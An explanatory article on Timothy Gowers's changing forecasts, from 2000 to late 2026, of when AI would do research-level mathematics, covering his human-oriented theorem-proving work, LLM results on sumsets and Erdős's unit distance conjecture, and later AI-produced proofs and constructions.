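# Timothy Gowers's forecasts on when AI will do research-level mathematics

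## Who is Timothy Gowers, and what did he predict before AI could do research mathematics?

Sir Timothy Gowers (born 1963) is a British mathematician who won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 1998. He won it for work connecting functional analysis, which deals with infinite-dimensional spaces, to combinatorics, which deals largely with finite structures such as networks and sets of whole numbers. He is Professor of Combinatorics at the Collège de France in Paris. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Databases of Structured Motivated Proofs*, he also has a position at Cambridge, where he runs a group that tries to get computers to find proofs on their own, a field called automatic theorem proving. He has written a blog since 2007, and he set up Polymath, a project in which mathematicians solve problems together by posting their thoughts online. The University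 of Cambridge describes him and fellow Fields medallist Terence Tao as very early adopters of such ways of working.

Since 2000 Gowers has also predicted that computers will one day find proofs better than people do. For most of that time he was speculating about machines that nobody had built. By September 2026 he was writing that large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, could clearly prove interesting theorems. He had spent much of the intervening years trying to build a theorem-proving machine himself, using a quite different method.

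### What proving a new theorem involves

In 1975 the Hungarian mathematician Endre Szemerédi proved that, if N is large enough, any one per cent of the whole numbers from 1 to N must contain an evenly spaced run of whatever length you named in advance. For example, 5, 12, 19 is a run of length three. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.

A computer can quickly test one selection of numbers for evenly spaced runs, but no amount of calculation like this would prove the theorem, because there are infinitely many values of N and, for each large one, an astronomical number of selections. A proof has to cover all of them at once, and somebody has to think of it. Szemerédi's proof also implied an estimate of how large N must be, but the estimate was so enormous that Gowers thought it wasn't worth working out. Gowers found a different proof that gives a far smaller estimate, and it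 is among his best-known results.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard (2025) draws the same line between computing and reasoning in *Mathematical reasoning and the computer*. Computers have already changed mathematics by letting people compute efficiently, and he asks whether they will also help people reason, or reason themselves. Mathematicians have long used calculation inside proofs. For the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which concerns how many colours a map needs, a computer went through a large number of particular maps, as Freiberger and Thomas (2015) describe in *The future of proof*, but people produced the argument that those maps were enough.

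Competition problems require an argument, but whoever set the problem already has a solution, so the contestant knows that one exists and that a clever student can find it in an hour or two. Research-level mathematics means proving or disproving statements that nobody has yet settled. If a general statement is false, the task is to find a counterexample, an object for which the statement fails. The work can take months and fail, and mathematicians often end up changing the question.

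Checking a proof is another separate task. A proof assistant such as Lean is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* explains that such tools are meant to verify that an argument is correct. A person or a program must still supply the argument.

### The forecast of 2000

Gowers made his prediction in "Rough structure and classification", an essay that grew out of a 1999 conference in Tel Aviv and appeared in print the following year. Most of the essay is about problems in combinatorics, but in a section titled "Will mathematics exist in 2099?" he predicted that computers would gradually take over mathematicians' work. Computers were then mainly calculators. He expected them to become helpful, unthreatening assistants that a mathematician could discuss a problem with, and within a century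 to be better than people at proving theorems.

He illustrated the assistant with an imagined conversation. A mathematician asks whether a large enough set of the kind Szemerédi studied must contain three evenly spaced numbers. The computer says yes, because any number in the set works if the spacing is zero. The mathematician, a little irritated, rules that out, and the computer then suggests techniques to try and examples to consider. Little of what it offers is brilliant and much of it is standard knowledge in the field, but a colleague who could produce it that quickly would already be useful.

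Gowers predicted that after the handover, mathematicians would be skilled operators who got good results out of theorem-proving machines and thought of worthwhile things to do with them. He thought this a valuable skill, but hardly pure mathematics as people know it. The passage so alarmed Owl, the pseudonymous blogger who wrote *About some ways to work in mathematics* (2013), that Owl quoted it in more than one post.

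In 2000, no program came close to what Gowers predicted. His underlying reason for the prediction was that there is something objective in how people find proofs, a view he put most plainly at a panel discussion in 2015. Freiberger and Thomas, who reported the discussion, give his example of a student who is hard-working but not too bright. An experienced teacher can imagine writing down, formally, how such a student might arrive at a proof, and a computer's task is not so different. With a well-organised database of existing mathematics as well, perhaps a computer could one day prove results as a mathematician does. The argument doesn't show how to get from this student to a first-rate researcher, and Gowers assumed that the two differ only in degree.

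### How the date moved

In June 2012 Gowers gave a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge titled *Will computers ever become mathematical researchers?* At the 2015 panel he said there was a good chance that human mathematicians would have made themselves redundant by the end of the century. He added that computers able to prove results would also become good at deciding which results to prove, and so would need no human guidance. One person who heard him at a joint mathematics meeting in Seattle recalls him similarly giving human research about 100 years, but the only source for this is that person's memory.

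Two years after the panel, Gowers (2017) gave a much shorter timeline. He wrote in *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?*, the abstract of another talk, that computers would "probably surpass humans at finding proofs within a small number of decades". This claim is narrower than his 2015 one because it covers finding proofs but not choosing what to prove. But his 2000 essay was also about proving theorems, and there he had allowed a century.

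In April 2022, in *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project*, Gowers wrote that it was not unreasonable to expect, within a few years, programs that would be useful at the level of a first-year undergraduate. He called programs that solved genuinely difficult problems "a more distant dream". He was talking about programs built with his own approach, so the remark is a poor guide to what he expected of AI in general. In G-Research's *An interview with Sir Timothy Gowers*, from January 2023, he said that automatic theorem proving would change things quite a lot and might, in the extreme, put mathematicians out of business, but he didn't say when.

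### Owl's objection

Owl accepted that computers might take over some of mathematics, and expected them eventually to outdo humans in Hungarian-style combinatorics, the tradition of Paul Erdős and Szemerédi. Owl thought a nearly exhaustive search would beat human insight there, as it had in chess. But in Owl's view Gowers, who starts from a problem and looks for a solution, was wrong to assume that mathematics as a whole works like that.

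Owl described a different way of working. Owl followed talks, papers and textbooks in many areas with no particular problem in mind, and heard a visiting speaker sketch the proof of a theorem. A theory Owl had picked up from a French seminar seemed to let part of that theorem carry over to an entirely different setting, but there was an obstacle, so Owl set the idea aside. Two or three years later, a preprint sent for unrelated reasons arrived in the post. It contained exactly the missing piece, and Owl had a proof within a month. Nobody had posed a question at any stage that a computer could have taken as input.

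Owl also pointed out that some of the best problems do not have true-or-false answers. Alexander Grothendieck's great achievement in the theory of algebraic varieties over finite fields was largely to find the right definition of a "cohomology". This is a way of extracting something like shape from the solutions of equations in number systems where ordinary shape makes no sense. Owl could not imagine a computer inventing such a definition.

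Owl's complaint is that theorems are the lesser part of mathematics, so it doesn't undermine the prediction about proving them. It does more to weaken the idea that mathematicians would have nothing left to do but operate machines. Gowers's remark about computers learning to decide what to prove partly answers the complaint, but choosing among statements is not the same as inventing the concepts needed to state them. Owl's case also rests on what Owl could not imagine, which is weak evidence about what machines will do.

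### A bet on human methods

In a talk at Microsoft, *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?*, Gowers described a machine-oriented approach, which uses the speed and memory of computers to go beyond what people can do, and a human-oriented approach, which tries to make a computer find proofs as a person would. He said that machine-oriented work was more fashionable, but that the field had reached an impasse and would have to return to the human-oriented approach to get past it. He put years of effort into the human-oriented approach himself.

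Both approaches face a very large search. At each point in a proof there are many steps one could try, and each opens up more, forming a branching structure called the search tree. With ten options at every point, a proof of twenty steps is one of 10²⁰ routes. Alan Turing's work implies that no algorithm can tell, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Yet mathematicians regularly find long proofs with remarkably little backtracking. They must be pruning the tree, that is, dropping unpromising branches before exploring them, and Gowers wanted to know how they do it.

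His first substantial attempt was a program written with Mohan Ganesalingam, whose doctoral thesis was on the language of mathematics. The program solved fairly simple problems and wrote up the answers in ordinary mathematical prose. In March 2013 Gowers posted some of its answers on his blog beside answers by people and asked readers for their opinions. He didn't reveal until April that one of the writers was a program. The LessWrong post *Ganesalingam and Gowers on automated theorem proving* contrasts this readable output with that of existing systems such as Coq, a proof assistant that had by then completely verified the odd-order theorem, whose original proof ran to 255 pages. The blog experiment tested the style of the program's answers and showed little about whether its method could prove hard theorems.

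The larger attempt began in April 2022, when the Astera Institute gave Gowers a grant for a group in Cambridge, initially for about three years. He called the approach GOFAI, for "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", which meant understanding how people do a task well enough to program a computer to do the same. He would not be satisfied with a program that found proofs by large searches, even feasible ones. He thought that letting a computer try "silly" options no person would consider avoided the central question.

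This is close to the opposite of machine learning, in which programmers do not write the rules. Gowers noted that it is hard to write down what distinguishes a picture of a dog from a picture of a cat, but that a neural network can learn to tell them apart from examples. The network adjusts many internal numbers until its answers are right, and the result does not necessarily explain how people recognise dogs. In 2022 he thought this kind of learning was weak at what mathematics needs most, including reasoning, learning from a few examples and anything that requires real understanding. He soon added a note to the post saying that readers had told him of progress on some of these points that he had not known about.

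Others doubted the plan from the start. Zhangir Azerbayev (2022), in *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto*, suspected that the human method of finding proofs is "illegible", meaning that nobody could write it out as rules a person can follow. He argued that playing the board game Go at a human level already seems to require an illegible method, and that Go is probably far simpler than the search for proofs. But he allowed that Gowers might find mathematics to be more orderly than it looks. Ten years earlier, Owl had asked more crudely why a theorem-proving machine should imitate a mathematician, since cars do not walk and no chess computer plays the way people do.

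On its site, *Human-Oriented Automatic Theorem Proving*, the group kept its focus on traditional programming but hoped that some of the work would feed into machine learning. Gowers's tone was more tentative when he later returned to the Newton Institute to give a talk called *What role is there, if any, for human-oriented automatic theorem proving today?* He also took on a project to build a database of "motivated" proofs, which set out how someone might have come to think of each step. Renaissance Philanthropy expects the database to help train AI models, so insights that the group had meant to program by hand would now serve as training examples.

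In September 2026, Gowers wrote a blog post about his decision not to sign a declaration on AI and mathematics by 25 other Fields medallists. In the post, *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) conceded that LLMs can clearly prove interesting theorems without the kind of insights his group has had, and so "one of the main motivations for our work has disappeared". He still thinks it valuable to understand how people find proofs. But the group has had to accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's name for a pattern in AI research in which general methods that use more and more computing power overtake methods built on human knowledge. Gowers and his colleagues had always known that this might happen to them, but they were surprised by how quickly it did.

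## How did his estimates change between AlphaProof and May 2026?

In July 2024 Gowers marked the answers that two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, gave to that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students. He shared the marking with Joseph Myers, who chaired the IMO's problem selection committee that year. Together the systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

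AlphaProof drew little on the human-oriented approach that Gowers had backed. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), it combined a language model with AlphaZero, a learning algorithm that had mastered chess and Go, and searched for proofs in Lean. It trained on each proof that Lean confirmed. It worked through millions of problems this way before the competition, and during the competition it trained on its own variations of the competition problems.

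The systems had some advantages over the students. People first translated the problems into formal language for them. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days over the others. They solved neither of the problems in combinatorics, Gowers's own field. But he called one of their constructions "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". He was revising his view of what machines could already do, and he attached no date to it.

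After AlphaProof, the research group Epoch AI asked Gowers and three other mathematicians whether AI could eventually automate mathematical research. Gowers expected that AI would eventually be able to do everything a human mathematician does, which "would take the human out of the loop", but Epoch AI reports no date from him. Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, guessed it would take about ten years, while Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years. In the nearer term, Gowers expected AI to help with techniques that are routine only for specialists.

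In May 2025 Gowers gave a talk near Paris titled *Why are LLMs not Better at Finding Proofs?* (2025). Two months later, experimental LLMs from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at that year's IMO, just enough for gold. OpenAI's was a reasoning model, an LLM trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. According to a company statement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model kept to the students' time limits, read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. AlphaProof had needed extra days and translators a year earlier. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) played down the medals, because the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve.

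In November 2025 Gowers described on Twitter how AI had helped with his own research. While trying to prove a result, he had identified a statement that looked true and would be useful if it was. He gave it to GPT-5, which proved it in about 20 seconds using a lemma, or auxiliary result, that he had never heard of, from slightly outside his main areas. He was confident that he would have found a proof himself in about an hour. AI had become the helpful assistant he had imagined in 2000, and he concluded that mathematicians had entered a "brief but enjoyable era" in which AI greatly speeds up their research but can't yet do it without them.

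### The ChatGPT 5.5 Pro experiment

By the spring of 2026, LLMs had solved several of Erdős's open problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In his blog post *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (8 May 2026), Gowers wrote that at first one could laugh this off, because many of the "solutions" were already in the literature or followed very easily from known results. But he had come to think that if a problem has an easy solution that people have missed, an LLM has a good chance of spotting it.

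Such successes were still a small share of attempts. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao described them as scattered "among a big sea of unreported failures". Google DeepMind's researchers tried their mathematical agent Aletheia on 700 open problems, and only 6.5 per cent of its answers were usable, according to The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*.

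In about the last week of April, Gowers gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro several questions from a different kind of source, a combinatorics paper by Mel Nathanson that introduced a new quantity. Such papers often raise more questions than their author has time to think about, and some of the questions are probably not very hard. Supervisors value these papers as a source of first problems for research students.

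The questions are about sumsets. The sumset of a set of whole numbers consists of all the different totals made by adding two of its members, including a number added to itself. The set {0, 1, 2} gives five totals, from 0 to 4, while {0, 1, 3} gives six (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6). These are the smallest and largest possible sizes for a set of three numbers. In general, the sumset of a set of k numbers can have any size from 2k − 1 to k(k + 1)/2.

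Nathanson had proved that one can get every possible size using only sets of numbers from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1, and he asked whether smaller numbers would do. For k = 20, his bound is more than a million.

After 17 minutes and 5 seconds, ChatGPT produced a construction whose largest number grows only like k², which is 400 for k = 20. No construction can improve on that by more than a constant factor, because the largest sumsets contain about k²/2 different totals, and the numbers must be large enough to produce that many.

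Gowers traced the improvement to a single change, the use of a different Sidon set (a set in which different pairs of numbers always have different sums). Both proofs combine a Sidon set with an evenly spaced run of numbers, which produces few sums. If one unravels Nathanson's proof, his Sidon set seems to consist of the powers of 2, which grow exponentially. ChatGPT used a Sidon set that grows only quadratically, of a kind mathematicians have long known. The change looks obvious once one describes Nathanson's proof this way, but Nathanson himself had not, and Gowers could not tell whether ChatGPT had.

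ChatGPT took another 2 minutes and 23 seconds to write up the argument as a preprint, and Gowers convinced himself that it was correct. ChatGPT then easily solved a variant in which one may not add a number to itself.

### From exponential to polynomial

Next Gowers asked about adding h numbers at a time instead of two. He was much less optimistic, because with larger h some sizes never occur. For example, if you take three numbers and add them three at a time, you can get 7, 9 or 10 different totals but never 8. Nobody has a complete description of the possible sizes. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had found one that holds when k is large enough, and his constructions gave a bound that was exponential in k for each fixed h. ChatGPT therefore had an existing argument to tighten. It did so in five steps:

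| Gowers's request | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Improve Rajagopal's bound | 16 min 41 s | A bound exponential in roughly the square root of k |
| Write this up as a preprint | 47 min 39 s | A preprint that Rajagopal thought looked correct |
| Try for a polynomial bound | 13 min 33 s | Optimism, with some technical statements left to check |
| Check those statements | 9 min 12 s | The checks succeeded |
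| Write this up as a preprint | 31 min 40 s | A proof of a polynomial bound |

The five steps took just under two hours in total, two-thirds of which went on the write-ups. A polynomial bound grows like a fixed power of k, and any exponential bound eventually exceeds it. Rajagopal read the final preprint and said it was almost certainly correct, both in its ideas and line by line.

At Gowers's invitation, Rajagopal explained the result in the same blog post. He considered the first improvement a routine modification of his own work, but the second impressed him. To produce all the possible sizes, he had needed sets in which a known number of sums coincide, and he had used geometric series such as 1, 4, 16, 64, together with 0. In that set, 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 equals 4 + 0 + 0 + 0, and 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 equals 16 + 0 + 0 + 0. Each coincidence reduces the number of distinct totals by one. Sums of four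 numbers coincide in no other way, so the distinct totals are easy to count. The drawback is that the numbers grow very quickly, with the twentieth term of the series already about 275 billion.

Rajagopal had no idea whether much smaller numbers could produce similar coincidences, so he asked ChatGPT through Gowers. ChatGPT started from a set of numbers in which sums of fairly few elements coincide only when they have to. It then put four times each number into the set. Each number and its quadruple supply a coincidence of the kind Rajagopal needed. In a geometric series, each quadruple has a quadruple of its own, and so on, so the numbers grow exponentially. ChatGPT's pairs do not form a chain, so the numbers can stay polynomial in size. The new set has only about half as many of these relations as a geometric series of the same length, but that is enough for the proof.

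Rajagopal wrote that he would be very proud to have such an idea after "a week or two of pondering", and that as far as he could tell it was completely original. The rest of ChatGPT's proof is very similar to his own. The new bound is also very loose. Rajagopal calculated that numbers up to about k to the power 10h³ are enough, which is k²⁷⁰ for h = 3. The only lower limit he gives is about kʰ, or k³ in this case, and nobody knows where the true value lies between the two.

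Gowers stressed that his own mathematical input was zero, but the model did have human help. Rajagopal had supplied the framework, and his question about replacing the geometric series pointed to the part of the argument that had to change. The Decoder's headline therefore overstated the model's independence when it credited the model with doing the work with "zero human help".

Gowers thought the result would make a perfectly reasonable chapter of a combinatorics PhD. He didn't find it amazing, because it "leant very heavily on Isaac's ideas". But a student who wanted to extend those ideas would have needed quite some time to digest Rajagopal's paper, find where it was wasteful and learn its algebraic techniques, while ChatGPT had done the equivalent in an afternoon. In his other recent collaborations with LLMs, Gowers had found them useful but had not yet seen them produce "game-changing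 ideas".

He also doubted how far the result carried over to other fields. Combinatorics is mostly driven by questions, whereas the more exploratory work Owl had described also requires mathematicians to tell an interesting observation from a dull one. Gowers didn't know how good LLMs would be at this. He thought his comments would almost certainly be out of date within months.

### The unit distance conjecture

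On 20 May, twelve days after the post, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly distance 1 apart when n points are placed in a plane. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2n.

Erdős showed in 1946 that one can do better by rescaling the grid. A point well inside an ordinary grid has twelve others at a distance of exactly 5, such as the one three steps across and four steps up. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes all of those distances 1. By choosing distances that occur more and more often, Erdős got a number of pairs that grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs should stay below n¹⁺ᵟ once n is large enough.

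OpenAI's model found arrangements that break this limit for some fixed δ and infinitely many values of n. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The model was a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI had been testing on a collection of Erdős problems. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the proof that takes only two older results as given.

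The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with an endless sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Number theorists already knew that suitable sequences existed. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom et al., 2026) gives a simplified proof, with comments from each of its nine authors, including Gowers and Sawin. Sawin explained why people would have missed the idea. The natural first step is to try a single new number system, but this gives exactly the bound Erdős already had, so there seems to be no reason to try a whole sequence.

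Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given several mathematicians early access to the result and then published their reactions. Gowers had also written that he was "fortunate to have been given access" to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. None of the nine authors lists OpenAI as a funder in the acknowledgements of the mathematicians' paper.

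Gowers first heard of the result on a video call with the AI researcher Sébastien Bubeck, and mistakenly thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening "adjusting my world view", because a proof meant it might be all over for mathematicians very soon. The next morning he learned that the model had disproved the conjecture, and was greatly relieved. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things until it got lucky. He did not say that this had happened.

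He tried to make this difference precise with a measure his group in Cambridge had been discussing. It defines the difficulty of a proof as roughly the length of the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it, with hints that few experts would have thought of counting for more. For the unit distance problem, Gowers's first hint was to look for a counterexample. This hint only chooses between two options, but it is valuable because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Gowers had thought about the problem a little himself and had never considered that the conjecture might be false. The second hint was to generalise Erdős's grid, and Sawin suggested a third about using a sequence of number systems. Gowers had the impression that the full list would be fairly short. He guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated solution of a closely related Erdős problem would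 need a much longer list, though he admitted to "speculating wildly".

His co-authors' accounts partly support him. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that a group with their expertise would have found the counterexample if it had spent as much time looking for it as they spent studying the AI's proof, but that nobody would have had a reason to assemble such a group. But Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number systems and failed. He had thought of letting them grow more complicated but found the prospect "very scary", and he warned against calling a proof obvious once it is finished. Arul Shankar, who read the model's working, thought it showed original and ingenious ideas. A short list of hints may therefore understate how hard they were to carry out.

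Gowers took little comfort from his own argument. He wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most prestigious journals, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation, and that no earlier AI proof had "come close to that". Twelve days earlier, he had compared an AI result to a chapter of a PhD thesis. The two results came from different models, so the gap between them doesn't measure twelve days of progress, but it shows how far his assessment of AI moved.

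He now bet that progress was not about to level off, and that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected. Even if progress did stall, he thought, mathematicians had probably entered an era in which they would find it very hard to compete with AI at solving problems. He added in a footnote that AI would probably also soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. On 8 May he had not known what to expect from AI outside problem-solving.

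## What did he think AI still lacked in August 2026, and has it caught up since?

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved ten major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In a blog post on 12 August, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers called the results "extraordinarily impressive" and wrote that he had not necessarily expected to see one of them in his lifetime. But he doubted that LLMs were better than people at every part of mathematics. If they were, he would have expected "much more of a flood of results", because they work so much faster than people.

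He also noticed that LLMs had solved almost all of their most famous problems by finding counterexamples rather than proofs. He named four, including the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and is about when a map built from polynomials can be reversed. An AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture on a Sunday in July, and people had verified the answer by the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026).

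The other two were among OpenAI's ten. One was the first known group (a system of symmetries) that is not "sofic", meaning that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate it. The other is in Ramsey theory. If you draw a red or blue line between every two of six people, three of them must form a triangle of one colour. With five people you can avoid this. OpenAI proved that as you allow more colours, the number of people needed to guarantee such a triangle grows faster than any exponential.

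### Why logical form does not explain the pattern

Gowers showed that the usual definition of a counterexample, an object for which a general statement fails, is too broad. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is some N beyond which every odd number is the sum of three primes. The opposite claim is that for every N, some odd number beyond N is not such a sum. Vinogradov's N is an object for which this claim fails, so by the usual definition he found a counterexample. But nobody thinks of his theorem that way, because all the work goes into showing that an arbitrary large odd number is a sum of three primes, rather than into finding N.

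Gowers compared this with a result that Efim Gluskin proved in 1981 about symmetric convex shapes in n dimensions, such as balls and cubes. Each shape defines a way of measuring length in the space, which makes it a normed space. To find the distance between two shapes, mathematicians stretch and tilt one until it fits as snugly as possible inside the other. The distance is the factor by which they would then have to enlarge it to cover the other completely. A theorem of Fritz John implies that no two shapes are more than n apart, so the distance in 100 dimensions is at most 100. But familiar shapes are much closer. The 100-dimensional cube and octahedron, for example, are at most 10 apart.

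Gluskin showed that some pairs of shapes nevertheless come within a constant factor of John's limit. He chose shapes at random, with corners at the standard points on the axes, at a handful of random points the same distance from the centre, and at the opposites of all of these. Two shapes made this way are very probably far apart.

Vinogradov's result is plainly a theorem and Gluskin's is plainly an example, even though they have almost the same logical form. In both, there is some constant such that, for every n (or every large enough n), objects with a certain property exist. Gowers explained the difference by what makes each result hard. Primes are easy to find, and the whole challenge in Vinogradov's result is to make three of them add up to n. Shapes in n dimensions are just as easy to find, but the challenge in Gluskin's result is to make them far apart, and the value of n hardly matters.

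Existence problems also turn up throughout mathematics. Someone proving a theorem may need to find an intermediate property that follows from the assumptions and implies the conclusion, or a stronger statement that is easier to prove by induction. If LLMs were especially good at existence problems, that ought to help them with proofs too.

Gowers added that people tend to reserve the word "counterexample" for something that refutes a claim they had good reason to believe. By that standard, two of his four cases hardly qualify. He doubted that many experts had strongly believed all groups to be sofic. He had once worked on the Ramsey problem and tried to prove what turned out to be the right answer, so he saw OpenAI's finding as an example of what he had weakly expected.

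### The "nose"

In Gowers's own explanation, LLMs certainly have two advantages. They know a great deal of mathematics, so they can probably find any solution that uses fairly standard arguments, and they are fast enough to fail many times. They should therefore do best on problems where a good method is to try lots of ideas, not necessarily new ones, until one works. People don't have time to work like that, but Gowers thought they were still better at digging deeper into a problem until the solution becomes clear.

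He listed eight ways of looking for an example and suggested that LLMs would be better at some than others. They should be good at running through a stock of standard examples, or at choosing at random as Gluskin did. Successive approximation, where you make a guess, work out why it fails and use that to make a better one, might be harder for them. Another method is to specify almost nothing about the object at first, start proving what you want to be true of it, and see what you have to assume along the way. Both of these methods require you to judge whether you are making progress.

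Gowers called the judgement that lets mathematicians prune the search tree a "nose". He thought that if people kept an edge anywhere, it would be on problems where the tree is so deep and has so many branches that even a computer must prune ruthlessly to search it.

Gowers's evidence that LLMs lacked a nose for promising approaches was thin, and he did not claim it was scientific. Experts had often been amazed by AI solutions, then looked more closely and decided that the approach wasn't very novel and that a suitable person could have found it with a small hint. When he discussed open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, it often proposed approaches that seemed much less promising once he had thought about them. It would also report that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded encouraging at first but less so after five such reports without obvious progress.

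He gave two reasons why training might not give an LLM a nose for promising directions. Published proofs are tidy and hide how their authors thought of them, so an LLM sees few examples of fruitful and fruitless directions. And a system that knows so much and searches so fast has little need to narrow its search. Its methods might be very inefficient by human standards without anyone having noticed, because it had not yet been given problems where the inefficiency made it fail.

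The first reason is weaker than it looks. Gowers pointed out that people don't learn research from published proofs either, but by doing it. AI systems can learn that way too, as AlphaProof did from its own proofs. Gowers suggested rewarding a model for solutions while penalising it for exploring too many dead ends or taking the answer from the literature, which might push it to work more like a person.

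He did not rule out that further training alone would give LLMs a nose as good as ours "within a year or two". He expected them to clear this hurdle, probably "quite soon", though perhaps less easily than earlier ones. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* complained that others had reduced this view to scepticism.

### The cap-set test

It would be hard to tell whether an LLM's idea was original, because the idea might be somewhere in its training data. Gowers wrote that he would be confident that an LLM could produce original ideas if it found a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem.

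The card game Set gives a small version of this problem. Each of its 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature takes one of three values. Three cards form a "set" if, for each feature, their values are all the same or all different. You can lay out 20 cards with no set among them, but not 21. The cap-set problem asks how many cards you can lay out without a set when each card has n features and the deck has 3ⁿ cards. It is closely related to Szemerédi's theorem, because three cards form a set exactly when they are evenly spaced in arithmetic where 3 counts as 0.

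Before 2016 the best upper bound was slightly better than 3ⁿ/n. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt, using a new idea of Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach, lowered it to about 2.756ⁿ. For cards with 1,000 features, this cut the limit from around a thousandth of the deck to less than one part in 10³⁰. The proof takes a few pages and uses polynomials in a way that Gowers, who knew the field well, had never thought of trying. Other mathematicians then rushed to find out what else they could prove with the technique.

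Gowers wanted an LLM to produce a method of that kind, one that was surprising, hard to stumble on, and in hindsight beautiful and natural. Such a method would convince him that an LLM had cleared the hurdle, but an LLM could clear it without producing one. He set no deadline, and the test depends on what surprises him.

### The flood arrives

On 6 October, eight weeks after the post, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the problems as fully solved and had settled special cases of another 27 per cent. Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21 per cent, were counterexamples. By 10 October, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*).

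Gowers had argued that people must still have an edge because there had been no flood of AI results. After the release, that premise no longer held. OpenAI's model still produced no publishable result on more than nine in ten of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried, but people had not solved those problems either, so the failures are no evidence of a human advantage.

The results were also cheap. They took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. This counts against the idea that LLMs succeed only through enormous searches. The model may still have run a smaller search with many dead ends, since it can try a lot in three hours, and OpenAI published summaries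 of its attempts for only ten of the proofs.

Gowers's observation had been about the most famous results, so the share of counterexamples among hundreds of papers does not test it directly. The major results since his post are a better guide:

| Date in 2026 | Result | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | A fluid flow, with an outside force, that breaks down in finite time | Construction |
| 6 October | A large region that contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function | Proof |
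| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis | Proof |
| 2 December | A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | Proof |
| 2 December | A negative answer to the invariant subspace problem | Construction |
| 4 December | Exotic four-dimensional spheres | Construction |

The September result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can ever break down. OpenAI's model found a smooth flow that breaks down when a force acts on the fluid (Guillen, 2026, *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*). Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who was working on closely related problems and is in dispute with OpenAI over its conduct, called the result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997 (quoted in De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After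 Math*).

Three more results followed in early December. Radar Digital reported that Google DeepMind's AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, had proved one case of Cohen and Lenstra's predictions about class groups, which measure how badly unique factorisation fails in a number system. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an Anthropic model built an operator that doesn't. GeekRadar reported that an OpenAI model had constructed exotic spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

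In August, Gowers wrote that the strongest theorems LLMs had proved were mostly not on the level of their strongest counterexamples, but by late November this was no longer true. The list is split evenly between proofs and counterexamples, and the most famous result on it is a proof.

### How new are the methods?

Many experts found real ideas in the October papers. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expected people to do many new things with the papers' "clever new ideas" once they had understood them. The number theorist Frank Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, saw "some tremendous ideas" in papers he found atrociously written and in some cases wrong. He thought they had made "barely a dent" on the central problems of the Langlands program, a vast web of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. By contrast, OpenAI's list included every major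 open problem that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist who works on probability, had ever mentioned in public.

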